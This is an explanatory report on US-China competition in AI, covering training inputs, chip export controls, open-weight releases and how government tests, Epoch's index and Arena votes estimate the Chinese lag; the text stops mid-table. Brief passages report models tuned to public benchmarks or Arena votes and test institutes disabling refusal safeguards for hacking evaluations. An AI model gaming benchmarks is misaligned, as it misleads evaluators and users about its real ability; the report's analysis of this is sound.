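# US-China competition in artificial intelligence: how large the US lead is, what cheap data labelling contributes, and what chip export controls do

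## What the two countries compete over, and with what inputs

Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of the strongest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Both governments regard these models as a source of economic and military strength. Since 2022 the US government has restricted Chinese access to the most advanced AI chips. Chinese developers have still kept producing models that come close to the best American ones, and most of these developers let anyone download their models. People disagree about how close the Chinese models come and why, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they often mean different things when they say a country is "ahead".

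Developers in both countries need the same inputs: computing power (usually shortened to compute), data that people have prepared or labelled, and skilled researchers.

### How a large model is made

A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can predict text well. Much of what the model has learned is stored in the weights, as Scientific American explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

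Developers first collect data such as text, code, images and audio, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns general patterns from them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this step takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

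Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on worked examples, many of them written by people for this purpose. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. For some tasks, the reward depends on which of several answers human raters prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead. Developers thus use human labelling both in preparing data and in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* says post-training needs a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. Synthetic data (examples generated by software) is reducing the labour needed.

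Running the trained model for users, called inference, also uses compute for every query. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute for research and training, and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users.

AI companies spend only a small part of their research compute budgets on the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent went to those runs. The shares were 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts before listing in Hong Kong. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data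 and unreleased models. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that can learn this from the leader should be able to repeat the result for much less, and final runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is too close to OpenAI's to support it. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins.

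Research skill is the hardest input to count. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek's inventions as examples, including a way to cut the memory a model needs while it runs and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A shortage of chips can encourage such work, since a laboratory with few chips has more reason to try a risky idea that could save a lot of compute. But skill can replace compute only up to a point, because testing whether an idea still works in a large model also takes chips.

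Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer avoid some of these costs. It requires a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot on its own put a developer ahead of the leader. American companies and officials accuse several Chinese developers of distilling on a large scale, and the Chinese government rejects the accusation.

### The developers, and why most Chinese ones give their weights away

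The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceXAI also compete near the top. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models.

The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek, an offshoot of the investment firm High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap reasoning model that shook US stock markets. It previewed V4 in April 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University, makes GLM. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develops Doubao and has also released smaller models for anyone to use. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, also develops models. The start-ups are small by American standards. On Denain and Wu's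 figures, OpenAI's research compute budget for 2024 was about 35 times what MiniMax spent in a roughly comparable year, and 23 times what Z.ai spent.

Most of these companies publish the weights of their main models. They rarely publish the training data or the full training method, so specialists call the models "open-weight" rather than "open-source".

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes a March 2024 interview with Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, from before his company adopted the practice. He said that giving away a leading model would very likely be irrational: "It's the laggards who might do that instead." By August 2025, after Moonshot had openly released Kimi K2, he described the choice as a mixture of conviction and market strategy, and pointed to the customers it brings. A start-up that wants a legal assistant, for instance, can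 build one on top of K2. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, talks more about respect and building an ecosystem. The two accounts are compatible, but only Yang's implies that a Chinese developer might stop sharing its models if it took the lead.

Analysts disagree about whether the chip shortage is another reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company rely on the hardware of others who host the model, while it continues to sell its own subscriptions. Kotasthane and colleagues call the shortage explanation a myth. They point out that Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, has released more open models than any other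 company there, and that Meta gave away its Llama models even though export controls did not restrict its access to chips. They also cite idle capacity in Chinese data centres.

The Alibaba example is weaker than it looks. Earlier in 2026 the company kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 to itself. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the most likely reason is commercial, since a big cloud provider has the machines to serve users and other services to sell them. The shortage explanation would predict the same behaviour from a company with plenty of chips. With Qwen 3.8, though, Alibaba went back to publishing its top model and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Some data-centre capacity is certainly idle. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a staff paper of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, notes that data centres in some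 inland regions ran at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. That spare capacity evidently did not help Moonshot in July. All of this is consistent with Chan's more modest claim that scarce compute makes open release more attractive without fully explaining it.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to allow the practice. Luong says the state came late to the technology and wants AI widely used at home without depending on foreign software. Webster adds that officials may think they have time to intervene, because American developers are ahead and will probably meet any new danger first.

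That tolerance now has conditions. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts, and requiring exporters to register first. According to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited by ChinaTechNews in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), most AI technology will stay free to export, and DeepSeek and MiniMax already have clearance for open release. A Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interpreted the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop open releases if it wished. In December the state newspaper Global Times reported, in Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), that both companies were delaying the release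 of their most advanced weights. MiniMax had also removed some capabilities from the public version of its new M4 model and reserved them for approved Chinese research institutions. In August, Kotasthane and colleagues had expected graduated restrictions like these to appear in late 2028.

### The chip supply chain

Compute is the input the US government can most easily restrict, because a few companies control each step in making AI chips. Nvidia designs the best-known chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design their own. Most of these companies have no chip factories and send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which leads the world in fabricating AI chips, according to Epoch AI. The main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, is at least a generation behind. Kotasthane and colleagues mention rumours that only about 30 per cent of the chips from SMIC's newest process work.

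SMIC's difficulty is that it has to use older tools instead of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which factories use to print the finest circuits. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. MacroPolo, a think tank whose pages survive as an archive, put the price at more than $150 million per machine and the build time at 18 months.

A finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging then joins memory and processor into one unit, and TSMC dominates that step too. In 2025, memory and packaging limited how many AI chips could be made. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only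 about 12 per cent of its most advanced processor output. A country that learned to make good processors would therefore still need a supply of high-bandwidth memory.

### What the two governments say they want

The US government gives military reasons for restricting chips. *U.S. Export Controls and China*, from the Congressional Research Service, lists among the aims frustrating China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of turning commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. Officials also want to keep the US lead because they believe that whoever has the most advanced AI will dominate economically, technologically and militarily. Beijing describes American technology restrictions as an attempt to contain China's rise. When Washington threatened in July 2026 to add sanctions and bans on Chinese models, China called it "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry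 heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). President Xi Jinping, speaking in Shanghai that month, called for preventing "new historical injustice in AI".

### What "ahead" can mean

Most claims about the race compare the best models that the public can use. By that measure the United States leads by some months; Webster gives the consensus in Silicon Valley as roughly six. The ranking on any given day is less informative than it seems, because releases come in bursts. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), ABC News carried an Associated Press report that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one commercial index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released new models in the meantime.

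A company's best model may not be on sale. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, because the model was skilled at finding security flaws, and made a weaker version for everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that outsiders know little about what companies run internally. While American developers held models back and Chinese developers published theirs promptly, comparing public models probably made the American lead look smaller than it was. Now that Chinese developers are also delaying releases, their public models will be a less reliable guide to their abilities too.

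The gap in compute is much wider, though its size depends on what is counted. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, cites a Stanford estimate that American firms accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The estimate sorts chips by designer, so an Nvidia chip in a Shanghai data centre counts as American. Investment is closer to what people usually mean by a compute gap. Luong cites 2025 investment estimates of at least $350 billion for four American companies and less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Luong also cites a Bank of America forecast of up to $98 billion for China, based on a broader count.

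China leads on price. According to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a commercial index in January 2026, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments developers bill for) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. A low price is weak evidence of a low cost, because Chinese authorities subsidise both electricity for data centres and the use of models, and companies in a price war may sell at a loss. A lower price per token also saves less if the model needs more tokens to finish a task.

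The two countries also compete over adoption. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) describes companies moving from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones, and suggests that building the smartest model may no longer be enough to win. The usual evidence comes from download counts and from marketplaces where programmers choose between models, and neither includes people who subscribe directly to ChatGPT or Claude. Luong argues that adoption in factories and robots matters too, because small, cheap models there collect data that no American laboratory can buy. If the value lies in these uses, a chip rule aimed at the largest training runs misses much of it. Luong gives some examples, such as a factory in Guangdong that cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent, but does not measure how much the data have improved Chinese models.

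No single body of evidence covers all these meanings. When one organisation runs the same tasks on models from both countries, the scores show how many months the Chinese models trail. User votes and commercial indexes show what people prefer and what they pay. Fieldwork among data labellers and official employment figures show who does that work and for what wage, but only experiments on training data can show whether cheap labelling makes a better model. The US rules set out what a company may sell. Estimates of chips, factories and data centres show how much compute China has despite the rules, and prosecutions and press investigations show how some of it got there. Developers explain in technical papers how they get more out of the compute they have. The hardest question is whether Chinese AI would be further along without the controls, which can only be inferred because nobody can observe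 that world.

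## Controlled tests of how many months Chinese models trail

Testers estimate the lag in months by combining each model's results into one score, then finding when the best American model last had the same score as the best Chinese model. Three organisations publish most of this work: Epoch AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST, which by December 2026 was listing it as CAISSI. The three organisations' main estimates for 2026 range from four to eight months, mostly because they differ in what they test and what they count as catching up.

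### How test scores become months

A plain average of percentages would mislead, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and not every model has taken every one. CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. A model with ability θ (theta) solves a task of difficulty δ (delta) with probability

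p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. A benchmark with hundreds of questions therefore could not drown out one with a few dozen.

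CAISI scores models in points, much like chess ratings, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times V4's odds on any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 per cent. If V4 solves a harder task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 61 per cent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about 11 to 18.

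The difference looks smaller in ordinary benchmark scores. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 79 per cent and V4 solved 46 per cent. A benchmark usually contains some tasks that both models can do easily and some that neither can do, and these tasks bring the two average scores closer together.

To convert scores into months, CAISI plots them against release dates and fits a trend line through each country's frontier models. The American line runs about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. Chance variation in the scores hardly affects this result. If GPT-5 scored about 800 in August 2025, the American frontier gained about 54 points a month up to GPT-5.5, so V4's 28-point margin of error amounts to only about two weeks. The choice of tasks can change the estimate by much more.

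Epoch AI's single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the same idea with one more parameter. It treats a model's overall score on each benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that Epoch estimates separately for each benchmark. Where the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark separates models of similar strength well. CAISI's simpler version in effect gives every task the same slope. The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scaled everything else to match.

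The ECI covers many more models than CAISI can test, but Epoch AI can score a model only when enough public benchmark results exist for it. DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no ECI score in Epoch's data in late May 2026, a month after the model's release.

### CAISI's results from September 2025 to July 2026

CAISI's early evaluations compared scores without converting them into months. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model. Kimi solved 40 per cent of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark, against 73.5 per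 cent for GPT-5, which was three months older. But Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, with 93.1 per cent against 91.8 per cent.

The 2026 results are similarly uneven. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June and includes scores for V4 and several American models. The table below gives success rates in per cent. The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from the May evaluation of V4.

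| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39 | 32 (partly estimated) | 71 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 42 | 44 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | not listed | 46 | 79 |
| ExploitBench | Turning browser flaws into working attacks | 21 | not tested | 41 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 75 | 74 | 81 |
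| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 97 | 100 |

The mathematics scores are now too close to 100 to distinguish these models. China would appear to have practically caught up if we looked only at mathematics and science.

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench, a private software benchmark, but by only 7 on the public one. CAISI's results don't show how much of this difference comes from Chinese developers tuning their models to public benchmarks, a common explanation, and how much from weakness at long tasks. Tuning could explain it because CAISI kept PortBench private so that nobody could train on it. But the gap is just as large on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. PortBench and the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond both require a model to keep working through many steps, so weakness at long tasks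 could account for much of the difference without any tuning.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as capable as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's suite the lag was eight months. CAISI gave no lag in months for GLM-5.2 but judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2 came out.

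The scores are only weak evidence that Chinese developers closed two months of the gap between April and June. On the benchmarks used for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher than V4 on hacking puzzles and within about 2 points of it on everything else, including PortBench, where it scored slightly lower. The July results also leave out abstract reasoning, which was one of the five domains in May and one where V4 was far behind, so some of the apparent gain probably comes from the change in tests.

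### Epoch's seven months and its four months

Epoch AI has calculated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts the time since the leading American model last scored at or below that level, treating scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as equal. The lag therefore grows by one day every day until a stronger Chinese model appears, then drops. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

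A daily average like this tends to be higher than a lag measured on the day a strong Chinese model is released, because the lag is smallest that day. The newest models in Epoch's analysis date from December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. On Epoch's later scores, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026.

In a second analysis, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind and found the much-quoted lag of four months. Comparing this figure with the earlier one of seven months doesn't show that the Chinese lag has shrunk, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

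One reason is that the second analysis uses an easier test for catching up. Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

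Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 with an ECI score of 151.6. American models had first passed that score on 18 November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind at release and more than six by the end of May. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and some models from early 2026. Under the 5 per cent rule, K2.6 can therefore count as level with an American model later than Gemini 3 Pro.

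The other reason is that "open-weight" and "Chinese" have not always meant the same models. Epoch had earlier estimated the open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and it estimated the Chinese lag at seven months for almost the same period. For part of that time the strongest open-weight models were American. In July 2023 Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 113 on the ECI, while Baichuan1-7B, the only Chinese model Epoch had scored by then, got 90. The estimated open-weight lag, if it has changed at all, has widened slightly, from three months to four.

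Epoch also warns that four months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American companies don't release all of their best models. The weaker results on private benchmarks help explain why CAISI, which used some private tests, found a gap of eight months in the same spring.

### Cyber skills

The most widely reported sign of a narrowing gap comes from the UK's AISI. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of recent open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The study covers only cyber skills, and AISI says it does not support conclusions about other abilities. Some press reports left out that limit. NDTV presented the figures as a general comparison of Chinese and American models, and quoted a technology executive who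 predicted that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines and 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

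The range of four to seven months spans the results of two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. AISI considers the result from network simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. V4 also did worse on these simulations than the headline figure suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier in cyber skills. The earlier range of six to ten months comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, so the narrowing is harder to check than the current figure.

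A lag in months can also understate the gap in ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a model from February, in cyber skills, as AISI did on its short tasks. But in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded. A model level with Opus 4.6 was therefore much further behind the leaders in June than it would have been in March. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent.

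Kimi K3, released in July, was an early test of whether a Chinese model could repeat that jump, and it did not. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives credit for each stage of an attack, and K3's points came from the earlier stages. It never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

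In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. The two institutes did not state a lag in months. Their overall cyber score for K3 is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. Small differences in set-up also affect the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in this joint test and 21 per cent in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier.

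Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and CAISI published an assessment of its cyber skills on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, quotes CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It adds that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. If the two models were equally good at this, the lag on this skill would be about four months. But both could have the ability without being equally good, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Z.ai's own result for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, as reported by KrASIA, was 54 per cent, against 78 per cent for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

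Epoch AI has since built a version of its index from cyber benchmarks alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on this index, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That result, from November 2026, is at the upper end of AISI's range from July. Because the tests differ, the results don't establish that the gap has widened again, but they also don't continue the shrinking trend that NDTV's executive expected.

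### Objections to the government tests

CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win. The White House's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A reader could reasonably suspect CAISI of choosing benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly.

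CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It has also published findings that don't suit the Secretary's message, which a biased tester could have left out. In September 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but by May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

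Fixing the benchmarks in advance prevents CAISI from picking convenient results afterwards, but the benchmarks could still have favoured American models from the start. The best check for such bias is whether other testers get similar results. On short cyber tasks, AISI matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model as CAISI did, although the two institutes work closely together and Britain is an American ally. SaferAI, a French non-profit, also placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. On general ability, Epoch's stricter figure of six months equals the interval between GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2. These results make it hard to argue that CAISI invented the gap, though its estimate of eight months for V4 is higher than the others.

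Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, which is private, to see whether it is fair, though CAISI has described the task and promised a fuller account. PortBench is one of at least two software benchmarks, so it can account for at most a tenth of V4's score. The semi-private ARC-AGI-2 counts for up to a fifth, but an independent organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, created it.

CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own cloud servers instead of using DeepSeek's or Z.ai's service, so a wrong setting could have lowered the scores. To check, CAISI repeated DeepSeek's published test on GPQA-Diamond and got the same result. It did the same kind of check for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks. It also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

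These checks show that the models were answering questions properly. They all used question-and-answer tests, so they are weaker evidence that the models were run properly on long tasks, where the large gaps are. On those tasks, a model works inside a program that lets it run commands and read the results. CAISI used the same simple program for every model, while developers often tune their models to work with a particular one. AISI also did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them for this reason.

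Two further choices favour the American side. The institutes switched off some of the safeguards on American models so that they would not refuse hacking tasks, but ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards on. The testers also gave every model the same token allowance, regardless of price. In AISI's network simulation, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4, so someone with a fixed budget could give V4 many more attempts than these tests did. Equal allowances are suitable for testing which country has the more capable model, but not for deciding which model a customer or an attacker with $100 should use.

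### The newest estimate

The highest recent figure comes from Ahmed (2026), who warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware on 27 November, that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months. Ahmed linked this to export controls, China's chips and a crackdown on distillation. The figure is an upper limit on a possible future lag, while the other lags in this section were measured on existing models, so it is not evidence that the gap has already grown to nine months.

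The ECI could in principle show how far Chinese models trail. Epoch AI puts the best American model at 174 in November 2026. The highest Chinese score in its late May data was 151.6, for Kimi K2.6. Comparing these scores would exaggerate the gap, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out between those dates. Epoch also recalculates all scores as new results come in. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 moved from 144.6 to 146.5 between the two datasets behind Epoch's lag estimates.

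To trail by nine months in late November, a Chinese model would have needed to match the American frontier of late February, which was Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6. To trail by six months, it would have needed to match the frontier of late May, which was GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4. These scores are less than three points apart on the index, while the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 was eleven points wide, so a single new model's score would not be enough to determine whether the lag was six months or nine.

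As of early December 2026, the best-supported estimate is still that Chinese models trail US models by about six months in general ability, but it is based on models released by June. The newest measurement, Barry's six to seven months, covers only cyber skills.

A six-month lag is also a larger capability gap than it used to be, because the American frontier is advancing faster. It rose by about 6 ECI points in the five months to April 2026 and by nearly 15 in the next six and a half months, roughly twice as fast. In the spring, Epoch found that the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the frontier. At the newer pace, a model six months behind would trail by about 13 or 14 points, so Chinese developers could stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap keeps growing.

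## User votes, commercial indexes and developers' own scores

Some of the most widely quoted figures of 2026 put the best Chinese models only 2 or 3 per cent behind the best American ones. They come from user votes and public rankings, which measure different things from the controlled tests. Developers' own results also tend to show a smaller gap than the controlled tests do. Percentages add to the confusion because the percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same.

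### Arena votes and the figure of 2.7 per cent

On Arena, a public website, people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating in March 2026, with 1,503 points. The highest-rated Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, with 1,464. Stanford HAI expressed the 39-point difference as 2.7 per cent and concluded that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed".

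Expressing the 39-point gap as 2.7 per cent is meaningless, because only the differences between ratings matter on this scale. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction about which model wins. The gap would still be 39 points, but the percentage would fall to 1.6. The percentage also depends on which rating one divides by. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one as 3.3 per cent in one place and 3.4 per cent in another.

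It is more useful to ask how often voters would prefer the American model. If d is the difference in ratings, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 39, P is about 0.56, so voters would choose Claude Opus 4.6 over Dola-Seed in about 56 of every 100 pairings, ignoring ties.

Press accounts do not always name the Chinese model Stanford HAI used. Fortune (2026) named ByteDance's Dola-Seed, while China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 2.7 per cent figure without naming a model. Readers could easily assume the wrong one, because Stanford HAI's list of leading companies includes Alibaba, at 1,449 points, and DeepSeek, at 1,424, but not ByteDance. Claude Opus 4.6 would win about 58 per cent of votes against Alibaba's best model and about 61 per cent against DeepSeek's.

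The gap in ratings was also wider in March 2026 than a year earlier. In May 2023 the best American model led by more than 300 points, enough to win about 85 per cent of votes. By February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, enough to win close to half the votes against it. In March 2026 the gap was 39 points.

Votes are a poor way to tell the strongest models apart. Any leading model can answer many of the questions people ask, and few voters will check a long proof or wait an hour for a model to finish a task. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, and Dola-Seed was 17 points behind OpenAI's.

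Companies can also tune a model to win votes. Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that training on Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from Arena. They also warned that companies may test several versions of a model privately. American and Chinese companies can both do this, so it could distort the US-China comparison in either direction. Critics accused Meta of using specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, which Meta disputed.

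### Bloomberg's 6 per cent and 3 per cent

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, it had been 9 per cent in May and had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. In October Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3 per cent.

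The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) gave the scores behind the October figure in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 out of 100 on LiveBench, a public benchmark of questions with checkable answers. Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

A percentage gap makes more sense on LiveBench than on Arena, because a LiveBench score of zero means that the model got nothing right. But it still can't show how many months one country trails the other. If Chinese models always reached an American score six months late, the gap would be 33 per cent when the American score had risen from 50 to 75 over those six months, but less than 4 per cent when it had risen from 80 to 83. Scores often rise more slowly as they approach the maximum, so Bloomberg's percentages could have fallen even if Chinese developers had remained just as many months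 behind.

Chinese models also did less well in the rest of the LiveBench ranking than the headline suggests. V4.1 Flash came sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. OpenAI and Google have released new models since.

### Kimi K3: six weeks behind or five months?

Estimates of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed US models at its launch in mid-July 2026 ranged from about six weeks to six months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* relied mainly on Arena, which had ranked K3 first for building web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for general text. According to Fortune (2026), many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months.

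Moonshot was more modest about K3 than some headlines were. In its announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Kimi K3*, the company conceded that the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag in several ways soon after the launch. The last row of the table is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will take to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, counted from its announcement in April.

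| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
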